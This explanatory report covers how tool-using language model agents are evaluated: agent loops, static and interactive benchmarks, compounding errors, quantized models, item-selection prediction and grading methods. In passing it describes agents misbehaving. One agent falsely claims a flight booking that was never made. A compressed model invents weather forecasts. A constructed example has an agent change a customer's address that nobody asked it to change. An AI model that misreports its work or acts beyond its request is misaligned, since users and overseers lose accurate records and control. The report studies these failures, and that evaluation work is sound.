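# Evaluating Multi-Step Tool Use in Language Model Agents

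## How a tool-using agent works and how it can be tested

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls outside programs, reads the results and decides what to do next, until it finishes the task or hits a limit. Companies use these agents to repair software, search the web and handle customers' orders. In much of this work, one call depends on another. For example, an agent has to look up an order before it can cancel it, and what it finds may change which order it should cancel. Evaluating multi-step tool use means measuring how well an agent completes such a sequence of calls and identifying where a failed run went wrong.

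The cycle in its present form goes back to ReAct, a prompting method from 2022 in which a model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation of what the action returned. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from there and describes a matching shift in the tests. Early benchmarks checked whether a model could write one valid function call with the right arguments. Later ones check whether an agent completes a whole task in a setting that responds to its actions. Researchers still use both kinds of benchmark, and their scores measure different things.

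### The cycle, step by step

A language model only produces text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model writes a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. A program called the harness supplies the tools, executes the calls, manages what the model reads, and stops the run.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, the user's request and a list of tool definitions. Each definition is a schema that gives the tool's name, a description, and its arguments and their types. For example, the schema for Codex's shell tool has fields for a command, a working directory and a time limit. The provider's software then converts the prompt into tokens, the units in which models read and write text and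 providers measure usage, and the model generates new tokens in response.

The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* adds an identifier, so that the harness can match each result to the call that produced it. In Bolin's example, the model requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`. The harness parses the request, runs the command, appends both the call and the text of the file to the prompt, and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with the old one, so the input grows with every pass, which affects cost. Codex also keeps each request stateless, so the model's only information about the run so far is in the prompt. The prompt must fit within the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one query. When a conversation gets too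 long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute and continues from that.

The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call or when the harness stops it. Some harnesses set no limit unless the developer does. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes caps on the number of tool-use passes and on spending, both off by default.

A round is one generation by the model, and it may contain no tool call, one, or several. "Turn" is the more common word, but companies define it differently. Bolin counts everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply as one turn, even if it takes hundreds of calls. Anthropic's loop documentation counts each trip from the model to the tools and back. In its example, an agent fixing failing tests first runs the tests, then reads two files together, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports success. The agent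 makes five calls in four rounds, which Anthropic would count as four turns and Bolin as one. A limit of "ten turns" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition applies.

The environment state is the data that the tools read and change, such as files, database records and settings. The trajectory is the full record of one run, with every call, result and message in order. The trajectory can contain claims that don't match the environment state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. State tracking means that the agent keeps a correct picture of the environment state and of what it has already done.

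Anthropic also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. For example, the harness in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) returns a structured error message when the model makes a malformed call or invents a tool name, and the model can correct the mistake in its next round. A harness that ended the run at the first malformed call would give the same model a lower score.

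### A constructed example: two open orders

In an example made up for this report, a customer has two open orders with a shop and asks an agent to cancel the more expensive one and refund the card used to pay for it. The agent must then return a record in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with the order number, the card and the refunded amount in whole cents.

The agent has tools to find customers, list orders, run a short program, cancel an order and issue a refund. Its steps follow the logic that *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) describes for retail requests: identify the customer, pull up the account, open the relevant order, then act on it. A correct run takes five tool calls.

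| Round | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer(name="Dana Reyes", zip="60614")` | Customer `C-31`; default card `card_1` |
| 2 | `list_orders(customer_id="C-31", status="open")` | `W-104`: one lamp at 58.50 dollars, shipping 4.95, paid with `card_1`. `W-107`: two shelves at 32.05 dollars each, free shipping, paid with `card_2` |
| 3 | `run_code(...)`, a program that adds up each order in cents | `W-104`: 6345; `W-107`: 6410 |
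| 4 | `cancel_order(order_id="W-107")` | Status: cancelled |
| 5 | `refund_order(order_id="W-107", card_id="card_2", amount_cents=6410)` | Status: refunded |
| 6 | None | Final reply: `{"order_id": "W-107", "refund_cents": 6410, "card_id": "card_2"}` |

The agent needs code in round 3. Neither order comes with a total, and the most expensive item is in the cheaper order, so the agent has to add up items and shipping before it can compare the orders. It also has to round to the nearest cent when converting to cents, because Python calculates 64.10 times 100 as 6409.999999999999. Cutting off the decimals would give 6409 instead of 6410.

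The agent must track state throughout the task. It reads in round 2 that `card_2` paid for `W-107` and needs that fact three rounds later, when it could easily choose the account's default card by mistake. It also has to remember that it has already cancelled an order. If it forgot this after round 4 and listed the open orders again, it would find only `W-104` and could cancel that as the most expensive open order.

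The agent's last reply needs an exact format. A human reader would accept "64.10", or the record with a polite sentence added, but a program that expects a whole number in the field `refund_cents` would reject either one, even though the customer has received the refund.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest way to test this agent is to ask it for one call and compare the result with a reference call. The evaluator might write "cancel order W-107", supply the tool schemas, and check that the model produces `cancel_order` with that order number. The best-known test of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL. One item, reproduced on the UK AI Security Institute's *BFCL* page, supplies a function for binomial probabilities and has the reference answer `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and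 colleagues (2025) score calls using abstract syntax trees. A program breaks each call into its function name and arguments and compares those parts, so spacing and similar formatting differences do not affect the score.

*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) places this comparison in the first of three generations of checks. In the second, the evaluator executes the call and looks at the result. In the third, the evaluator compares the state that a whole sequence of calls leaves behind. Even when the evaluator executes a call, the model still faces only a single question if it never sees the result.

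In a single-call test, every model gets the same prompt, tools and answer key, and no second model has to judge the answers. *Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks for that reason. But a single-call test doesn't show what the model does with a result. In the two-orders case, the hard part was discovering that `W-107` was the order to cancel, and the single-call prompt already includes that information. Patil and colleagues themselves reported in 2025 that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, while memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems.

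A second method covers the whole sequence but takes it one step at a time, and supplies a correct history before each step. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, used this protocol on ToolBench, a collection of tasks built on 16,464 real programming interfaces from the marketplace RapidAPI. Let $\tau^*_{<t}$ be the reference trajectory up to step $t$. The agent writes a rationale and an action for that step alone,

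$$\hat{r}_t, \hat{a}_t = \text{Agent}(\tau^*_{<t}),$$

and the evaluator compares them with the reference rationale $r^*_t$ and action $a^*_t$. At step $t+1$ the agent's own output is gone, and the reference history takes its place. Shen and colleagues could then report how often the agent named the right action, how well its arguments overlapped with the reference, and how often it invented an interface that did not exist.

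They did this because the interfaces on RapidAPI change daily, and a blocked network, a broken service or an exhausted quota could ruin one agent's run but not another's. With recorded results, the test can run even when the services are down. Kher and colleagues use the same arrangement, which they call "teacher-forcing", to measure only the component that picks which tools to show the model, without the noise of earlier errors.

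But the substitution that removes a broken service also removes the agent's own mistakes. Suppose an agent adds up the orders wrongly in round 3 and loses a point. The evaluator then gives it the correct totals for round 4, so it picks the larger number and earns full marks for a cancellation it would have got wrong on its own. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method measures how a model responds from a correct state, but not whether it can build and maintain that state. It also cites a concern from the paper on CONFETTI, a benchmark for conversational function calling, that a correct history may inflate the scores of later steps because the model can imitate what it has just read. The method can also score an agent too low, since an agent that takes a different but valid route disagrees with the reference and loses points.

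The remaining method is a live run, in which the harness executes each call, the agent reads the actual result, and its mistakes stay in its context and in the environment. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* describes a typical set-up, in which the agent has up to eight rounds and the harness appends each tool's output before the next round. Kher and colleagues call a live run "free-running" and allow 20 steps.

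Laskar and colleagues further trained four small open models, of 4 to 14 billion parameters, on examples of customer-support conversations and used both procedures to test them on the same 84 conversations. When the models were given a correct history, training raised the average share of decisions that a judge model accepted from 28.5% to 47.7%. When the trained models had to continue from their own output, the best completed 8 of the 77 conversations that required tools, and two completed none. These completion figures are probably somewhat too low, because the replay accepted only calls that matched the reference exactly and so could reject a valid alternative. Even so, the improvement in individual decisions did not carry over to completing whole conversations.

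In a live run, the evaluator controls the task, the tools, the starting state and the limits, but not the path the agent takes. By round 3, two agents may face quite different situations, which makes it hard to compare them step by step. If an agent picks the wrong order in round 3, the evaluator can't tell whether it would have refunded the right one correctly, so runs that fail early leave later skills untested. Model outputs also vary from run to run, so a single attempt per task may mislead. A failing result doesn't show where the agent went wrong, so someone has to read the trajectory to find the mistake. Evaluators must also decide whether to judge success by the final state, the answer or the path, a question that single-call tests hardly raise.

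### What "static" means

In a static benchmark, the inputs are fixed, so the model's output never changes what it sees next. Single-call tests are static, and so is the step-by-step protocol on ToolBench, even when the supplied history is many calls long. In an interactive evaluation, the harness executes the model's calls, and their results affect the rest of the run. The distinction doesn't depend on how old the tasks are or whether anyone updates them. Shen and colleagues used ToolBench in both ways, first step by step against the recorded runs and then live with real calls to RapidAPI.

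BFCL's multi-turn part is the clearest example of a fixed task set that is still interactive, though only with the tools and not with the user. Kovalenko and Redchych describe it as 200 conversations with every user message written in advance. The model's calls run in simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency, so a file that the model deletes in one step is missing in the next. But a model that stops to ask "shall I delete this?" gets no answer from the script, and it fails the turn whenever the reference solution contains a call. The live replay that Laskar and colleagues ran has the same limitation. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, uses a second language model as the user, which can answer questions. This simulated user does not always behave the same way, so two runs of one agent on one task may turn into different conversations.

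## Whether static scores predict multi-step performance

Interactive evaluations cost far more than static ones. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix 500 real reported bugs in the original code. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each task costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with less than a cent per item on BFCL. If static scores predicted how well a model handles a long task, developers could skip most of the live runs.

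People who doubt that static scores predict multi-step performance usually give two reasons. Small error rates compound, so a model that almost always gets a single call right may still fail most long tasks. Live runs also require abilities that static tests don't measure, such as recovering from a mistake. Both points are true, but compounding is the weaker argument.

### Compounding errors and recovery

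Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and a single error causes the task to fail. The agent then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 95% accuracy per step, it completes $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of 20-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would need about 99.5% accuracy per step.

Because errors compound across steps, a single-call score of 95% does not imply 95% success on long tasks. Compounding alone does not change how models rank, however. If steps succeed independently, a model at 95% per step completes about 36% of 20-step tasks and a model at 97% completes about 54%, so the better model's lead grows. If compounding were the only difference between static and multi-step performance, a static test would rank models correctly and evaluators would only have to convert the scores.

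Recovery changes this. An agent that gets an error message, or notices that a total looks wrong, can often fix the problem in the next round. If it repairs a share $r$ of its errors, its effective success rate per step is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = 1 - (1-p)(1-r).$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, one step in a hundred stays wrong, and the agent completes $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, of 20-step tasks. The 36% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that agents never repair their errors.

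Differences in recovery can also reverse the ranking of two models. If one model gets 97% of steps right and repairs half of its errors, while another gets 93% right and repairs 90% of its errors, their effective per-step success rates are 98.5% and 99.3%. Over 20 steps, the first completes 74% of tasks and the second 87%. A single-call test would rank the first model higher because it measures only $p$, not $r$. However, repair takes extra rounds, and the agent or the harness has to notice the error, which is hard when a wrong tool result looks normal.

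The formula still assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, gave small Polish-focused models 67 tasks in a simulated weather service that required every tool call to be inside a fixed JSON wrapper. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the wrapper correctly for the first two tools in a chain. At the third, it dropped the wrapper and put the tool's name in the wrong field, so the harness rejected the call. It failed all six English three-tool tasks this way, although these contained only three distinct prompts. An average error rate per step would hide this pattern because nearly all the errors came at the third tool.

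Prejzner then let the harness make one attempt to repair each malformed step. The model passed five of the six tasks, and its pass rate on the whole set rose from 45% to 57%. A related model with 11 billion parameters stayed at 81% with the same repair. The recovery rate $r$ thus depends on the harness and on the kind of mistake a model tends to make.

One error can also lead to another. When Prejzner turned on random sampling, the larger model passed 49 and 48 tasks in two runs but only 8 in a third, where malformed wrappers in one step led to more in later steps.

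Errors also differ in severity, but a per-step average weights them equally. In the two-orders example, an agent that lists the open orders twice makes one unnecessary call. An agent that adds up the totals wrongly cancels the wrong order and has no tool for restoring it.

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to check the compounding formula against real scores. Its benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 dialogues with four user requests each. Some requests need one tool, some need several, and others need no tool or need the model to ask a question first. Later requests often leave out something the user said earlier, as when a question about the weather in Beijing is followed by "How about Shanghai?" A dialogue counts as a success only if the model handles all four requests correctly. Yu and colleagues tested 57 models, the newest from 2025,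 and none succeeded on more than 14.45% of dialogues.

Treating whole requests as independent predicts multi-request scores fairly well, even though the same assumption fails badly for calls within a single chain. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, handled 61% of individual requests correctly, so it would have a 14% chance of getting four in a row right if they were independent. Multiplying the success rates on each of the four requests gives 5.5% for GPT-5 and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, and their actual scores were 5.9% and 12.5%.

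But a constant error rate doesn't account for the decline in accuracy over a dialogue. Gemini 2.0 Thinking handled 78% of first requests correctly but only 50% of fourth ones. Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. Later requests depend more on what came before, and a model's earlier replies bias its later ones, so a model that has just called a tool tends to call one again even when it should answer directly or ask a question. The fourth request is harder than the first for any model, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the decline comes from the model's own earlier replies.

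### Abilities that only a live run exercises

A static test could miss an ability entirely. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for long-context tests, which measure how well a model uses information from a very long input. Skill with long documents might not carry over to agent tasks, even though a long run also fills the context window. An agent's context includes tool results and its own earlier decisions, and the agent has to produce plans and exact calls, whereas a long-context test usually requires a short answer.

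Li and colleagues ran ten models on General AgentBench, a collection of 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks for search, coding, tool use and reasoning over long documents. They compared the results with scores on three static tests, LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR. The correlations were weak overall, and there was almost none for coding and tool use. The one moderate correlation was between MRCR and the reasoning tasks. MRCR tests whether a model can keep track of repeated references in a long text, and the reasoning tasks mostly involve extracting figures from documents and calculating with them.

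Li and colleagues used an odd statistic to get this result. For each pair of models, they took the absolute difference in scores on the static test and on the agentic tasks, then correlated the two sets of differences. This ignores which model scored higher, so a pair counts as agreement even if one model beats the other by ten points on the static test and loses to it by ten points on the agentic tasks.

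The ten models' published static and agentic averages correlate at about 0.46. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.84, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best static average, 68.8, but came sixth on the agentic tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20 points lower than Gemini on the static tests but came second on the agentic tasks.

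The harness also seems to matter. General AgentBench offers the agent tools from every domain at once, so an agent with a coding task also sees search and customer-service tools. Li and colleagues also ran the same models with only the tools of the task's own domain. Those scores have a correlation of 0.69 with the static average, compared with 0.46 when all tools are on offer. The difference could easily be chance, but it fits what happened in the runs. With all tools on offer, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 40% of its calls on one customer-service benchmark, and about half on one web-browsing benchmark, to tools from other domains. A long-context test doesn't measure whether a model picks the right tool from a crowded list. Reading the long list was not the main difficulty, since cutting it from 42,000 to 24,000 tokens barely changed the model's score on the tool-use tasks.

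Fixed tests may also miss an agent's ability to converse with a user. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks with a simulated user. The user often starts with a vague complaint or a wrong guess about the cause and reveals more after each attempt. Like Bolin, Wu and colleagues count each user message as one turn. The harness runs the project's tests after every turn. The share of tasks solved by the four leading agents grew as follows.

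| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads after one turn, Claude Opus 5 from the second to the sixth, and GPT-6-Astra after the eighth. The same four agents also attempted 42 single-turn tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 78.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 64.3%. Those scores alone would have suggested that Fable would also lead in the longer conversations.

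But the sample is too small to support the exact order. GPT-6-Astra finished one task ahead of Claude Opus 5. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Wu and colleagues found significant differences between only 5 of the 55 pairs of agents in first-turn success, and 5 in final success. With a score that gives more credit for solving a task early, 17 pairs differed significantly. Fable also refused some tasks, and refusals count as failures. Single-bug tasks stop after five turns, so all gains after that come from the 22 tasks with two linked bugs.

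The agents reacted differently to the way the user talked. On the 50 single-bug tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the changeable user with one who always described the symptom clearly and guessed the cause correctly. On the 0-to-1 score that rewards early success, GPT-6-Astra rose from 0.58 to 0.66, Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.67 to 0.69, and Kimi-K3 fell from 0.47 to 0.43. Agents seem to differ in how well they cope with an unclear user, and a benchmark with complete bug reports doesn't test this.

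The UserSWE results suggest that success on one request may not predict success in a conversation. But because the first turn is itself a live run, they don't show whether a static test predicts performance on an interactive one.

Multi-step tests also disagree with each other. Yu and colleagues collected scores on several benchmarks for ten models. Of the ten, GPT-5 has the lowest score on WildToolBench, at 5.9%, and the highest on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, at 96.7%. This may be because WildToolBench checks calls against annotated paths, and redundant calls made up almost a third of GPT-5's errors. Since two multi-step scores can differ this much, a mismatch between a static score and a multi-step score is weak evidence about the effect of interaction.

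### Compressed models as a test case

Two models from different companies differ in many ways, which makes it hard to say why one is the better agent. Comparing a model with a compressed version of itself is cleaner, because the two are otherwise the same. Developers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, most often by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. If compression left static scores intact but damaged performance in live runs, the static tests would be failing to measure some ability that live runs require.

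Quantizing models to 4 bits lowered their scores more on interactive tasks than on mostly static ones in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's benchmark, ACBench, covers 15 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Scores fell by 1% to 3% on tool use and on workflow generation, in which the model breaks a task into a sequence of steps. They fell by 10% to 15% on a group of tasks that Dong and colleagues call real-world applications, which includes text adventure games, simulated science experiments and tasks with live tools. The tool-use scores are mostly static because they come largely from T-Eval, which, according to Yu and colleagues, treats tool calling as simple question answering.

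This is the best evidence in favour of a gap, but it isn't conclusive. The two groups of tasks differ in subject and difficulty as well as interactivity. The interactive group is also small, with 270 task environments. The models that Dong and colleagues ran on it had at most 8 billion parameters, and small models may have less spare capacity than large ones.

Prejzner started from a stronger hypothesis, that quantization damages agentic ability earlier than general quality. A model at 4 bits could then look fine on a standard benchmark while already failing as an agent. Prejzner tested three models at six levels of precision on PolAgentBench, which combines requests mostly in Polish with tool schemas in English. The table gives the share of the 67 tasks that each model passed without the repair step.

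| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 11 billion parameters | 81% | 84% | 75% | 54% | 72% | 4% |
| Bielik-Minitron, 7 billion | 45% | 46% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 15% |
| Llama-PLLuM, 8 billion | 19% | 18% | 10% | 22% | 22% | 1% |

Performance collapses between 3 and 2 bits in all three models, although they differ widely in ability and one comes from a separate model family. At 3 bits and above, performance does not decline steadily as the number of bits falls. Two of the models did at least as well at 3 bits as at 8. The largest model dipped at 4 bits, but the difference was not significant after Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for multiple comparisons.

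The hypothesis remains untested because Prejzner did not measure the general quality of the same compressed models. The flat curves are weak evidence against it, since they suggest little early damage to agentic ability. Prejzner also cites earlier work on Llama 3 that found severe losses on static benchmarks at 2 to 3 bits, so static and agentic scores may well collapse at about the same point.

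The two studies are also hard to combine because their baselines differ. Dong and colleagues found a clear loss at 4 bits compared with uncompressed models. Two of Prejzner's three models showed no clear loss at 4 bits, but Prejzner tested none of them above 8 bits.

### The case that static items can predict agentic scores

All of this evidence concerns static tests designed for another purpose. Song and colleagues asked whether some selection of static items predicts agentic scores even if whole static benchmarks don't, which is a better question for a developer on a budget.

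PACE starts with 19 non-agentic benchmarks, which together contain almost 60,000 items on subjects such as mathematics, coding, planning, visual puzzles and function calling. It also uses the scores of 14 models on four agentic benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; its multimodal version, in which bug reports include screenshots; GAIA, a set of research questions that call for web browsing; and SWT-Bench, in which the agent writes tests that expose a bug. For each agentic benchmark, PACE picks 100 static items and learns to predict a model's score from its results on them.

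PACE selects 100 items using two measures, relevance and leverage. The relevance of item $i$ is $|\rho_i|$, where $\rho_i$ is the rank correlation between the calibration models' results on that item and their scores on the agentic benchmark. The leverage $h_i$, computed from a singular value decomposition of the full table of models and items, measures how much the item contributes to the main patterns of difference between models. PACE chooses some of the items by highest relevance and the rest by highest $h_i \times |\rho_i|$.

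A linear regression on each group of items then gives a prediction, $\hat{y}_L$ for the first group and $\hat{y}_G$ for the second, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

$$\hat{y} = \lambda\,\hat{y}_L + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_G.$$

An agentic benchmark with a few hundred tasks gives only a noisy estimate of a model's ability. Song and colleagues therefore resampled the tasks many times and fitted their regression to all the averages, which keeps the regression from overfitting to one set of tasks. A separate regression on the differences between two models' results predicts which model is the better agent.

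There are far more items than models, so some items would match the agentic scores by chance. To guard against this, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the items and fitted the regression on the other 13, and then predicted the omitted model's score.

| Agentic benchmark | Mean error, in percentage points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
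| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The other way to save money is to run a random sample of the agentic tasks. According to Song and colleagues, this costs about 100 times as much as PACE for predictions of the same quality.

These results refute the strong claim that static tests carry no useful information about agents. They don't contradict General AgentBench, because Li and colleagues used three long-context tests unchanged, while PACE searches a huge pool for items that predict agent performance and fits weights to them. A developer who looks up a model on a static leaderboard doesn't get the benefit of that selection and weighting.

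PACE's accuracy is uneven, though. On SWE-bench Verified, it has its smallest error but also its weakest rank correlation, 0.67. This would be expected if the models' scores lie close together, because any guess near the average would then have a small error. PACE puts about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 14 models, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, and it drops to 0.39 without the resampling step.

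Song and colleagues say PACE's main limit is that its calibration models have to resemble the models whose scores it predicts. A new architecture or training method may make the predictions less accurate, so developers need to refresh the calibration set from time to time. PACE saves live runs on the next model, but somebody still has to run the agentic benchmarks on a range of recent models. PACE probably suits heavily quantized models poorly, since the calibration set consists of models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as their developers released them.

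All the agentic scores also come from one harness, OpenHands. Li and colleagues found that giving the agent every tool at once cut the average score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 7% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 31%. PACE would need new live runs to capture such effects, because a model's answers to static items stay the same when the harness changes. None of the four benchmarks includes a user who replies, so the results don't show whether static items could predict success in conversations like those in UserSWE.

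### Ranking a model and diagnosing its failures

A method may predict a model's score well without showing much about what the model gets wrong, and PACE is the clearest example. SWE-bench Verified is entirely text, but of the 100 items PACE picked to predict it, 65 test image understanding, while only 12 test tool calling and 7 test code generation. Song and colleagues explain that the picture puzzles separate the strongest models most sharply, while most of the calibration models can already handle direct code editing, so code-editing items reveal few differences between them.

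That makes sense for prediction, but it doesn't justify Song and colleagues' description of the selected items as a profile of the abilities each benchmark demands. A developer who took the profile literally would try to improve an agent's bug fixing by training it on visual puzzles. Another reason for caution is that the relevance formula uses the absolute value of the correlation, so an item that better agents tend to get wrong can qualify as easily as one they tend to get right.

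Models with similar scores can also fail in different ways. On WildToolBench, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 56.5% of requests correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 56.3%. Refusals made up 34% of Gemini's errors and 9% of Claude's. Claude chose the wrong tool or lacked necessary information in 20% of its errors, compared with 8% for Gemini. A developer would want to make Gemini more willing to act and Claude more careful.

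Prejzner's two Bielik models also fail in different ways in live runs, even though the smaller one is a pruned version of the larger. Quantized to 2 bits, both fail most tasks. The smaller model's typical failure takes four steps and about 9,000 tokens. In 37 of its 64 failures, the larger model gave a final answer at the first step without calling any tool, and it nearly always made up a temperature, a forecast or an alert. In 15 of those answers, it repeated the 7.5°C from an example sentence in its instructions. A pass rate doesn't distinguish between these kinds of failure, whether a developer measures it or predicts it from static items.

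## How a multi-step run is judged a success

A pass rate depends on both the agent and the rule for passing. A live run produces a sequence of tool calls, a changed database and a final message, and evaluators disagree about which of these should determine whether the run passes.

Evaluators use four main methods to judge whether a multi-step run succeeded. Reference matching compares the agent's calls with a sequence the evaluator wrote beforehand. End-state grading compares the environment's state after the run with the state a correct run would leave, regardless of how the agent got there. Milestone checking tests whether a few required events occurred, in any order the task permits. Trajectory scoring evaluates the full record of the run, including calls the task did not need.

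### The two orders, graded four ways

In the two-orders example, the agent should cancel order `W-107` and refund 6410 cents to `card_2`. Three possible runs depart from the original five calls. In the first, the agent issues the refund before it cancels the order, and the shop allows either sequence. In the second, it lists the open orders a second time before it cancels anything. In the third, it handles the order correctly but also changes the customer's address, which nobody requested, using an extra tool for editing customer records.

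| Method | Refund before cancellation | Orders listed twice | Address changed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference matching | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| End-state grading | Passes | Passes | Fails, if the comparison covers customer records |
| Milestone checking | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless a rule forbids the change |
| Trajectory scoring | Passes, if the rules allow either order | Passes, perhaps with a deduction | Fails |

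Reference matching rejects all three runs, although only the address change could harm the customer. End-state grading gets all three right, but only if the evaluator also checks data the agent had no reason to change. Checking only orders and refunds would miss the new address. Even a full comparison would miss the address change if the agent reversed it before the run ended. Trajectory scoring catches that case, but somebody has to decide in advance which extra calls matter.

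### Comparing the state that a run leaves

τ-bench is the best-known example of end-state grading. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated shop and a simulated airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent never sees. One customer, for example, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of the two is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know the amount for each.

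The score for a run is the product of two checks,

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

and each is either 0 or 1. The action check passes if the final database is identical to the one that the reference changes produce. The output check passes if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. For the water bottle, the agent must make one return, to the right card, and must mention both 54.04 and 41.64. It may look up records as often as it likes and word its messages freely.

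Comparing final databases only works if each task has a single correct final state. If a customer's instructions don't state a preference for a card, the customer could choose differently in two runs, and one of the two databases would fail the comparison. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the customers' instructions until they found no ambiguity. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks on which the agent rarely or never succeeded. They also acknowledge that a passing run may still break the policy. An agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm leaves the same database as one that asks.

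When τ-bench appeared in 2024, an agent using GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Current models do far better. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash passes 82% to 94% of tasks in the three domains of τ²-bench, which makes it hard to tell strong agents apart.

Keren and colleagues then generated harder tasks for the same three domains, and the same model passed only 28% to 61% of them. Their method starts from the tools instead of a story. A statistical model proposes plausible sequences of tool names, and a language model writes a task around each sequence. A second agent then tries to solve the task with scrambled hints, to confirm that it can be solved. Finally, they make the customer vaguer and less cooperative and add decoy records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. The new tasks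 more than double the number of distinct tool combinations. Because several kinds of difficulty changed together, we can't tell which lowered the scores most. But the results show that a model can score above 90% on τ²-bench and still often fail at similar tasks.

The multi-turn part of BFCL also compares states, but after every turn instead of once at the end. A turn is one user message and everything the model does before the next. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, who read the checker's code, the checker runs the model's calls in one copy of the simulated services and the reference calls in another. A turn passes if both copies hold the same public data and if every result that the reference calls returned also appears, in any order, among the results the model has received so far.

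The condition on results exists because looking something up doesn't change the state, so comparing states can't show whether the model did it. But the condition can also reject a valid shortcut. In the two-orders example, an agent that added up the totals without running a program would cancel the right order and refund the right amount. It would still fail because its results wouldn't include the program's output.

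A run can meet both conditions and still contain mistakes. The checker skips private data, including the file system's current directory, so a model can move to the wrong folder unnoticed until a later call exposes the error. BFCL's code also contains a check on the order of calls, but it is disabled.

### Required and forbidden events

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) uses a grading method that allows for several good solutions to a task. An agent might use different tools, use the same tools in another order, or succeed by trial and error. The benchmark has 1,032 test cases in a simulated phone-like environment with 34 tools. For each case, the evaluator lists milestones, which are events that must happen, and states which milestones must come before others.

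In one case, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. The cellular setting changes to on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the tool for sending messages with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with the exact phone number and roughly the expected text, after milestone 3.

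An agent that tries to send the message first, gets an error, turns the service on and tries again can still earn full marks. The grader gives each pairing of a milestone $m$ with a moment in the run a similarity between 0 and 1. It then searches for the assignment $f$ of milestones to moments that respects the required order and has the highest average:

$$S_{+} = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \text{sim}\big(m, f(m)\big).$$

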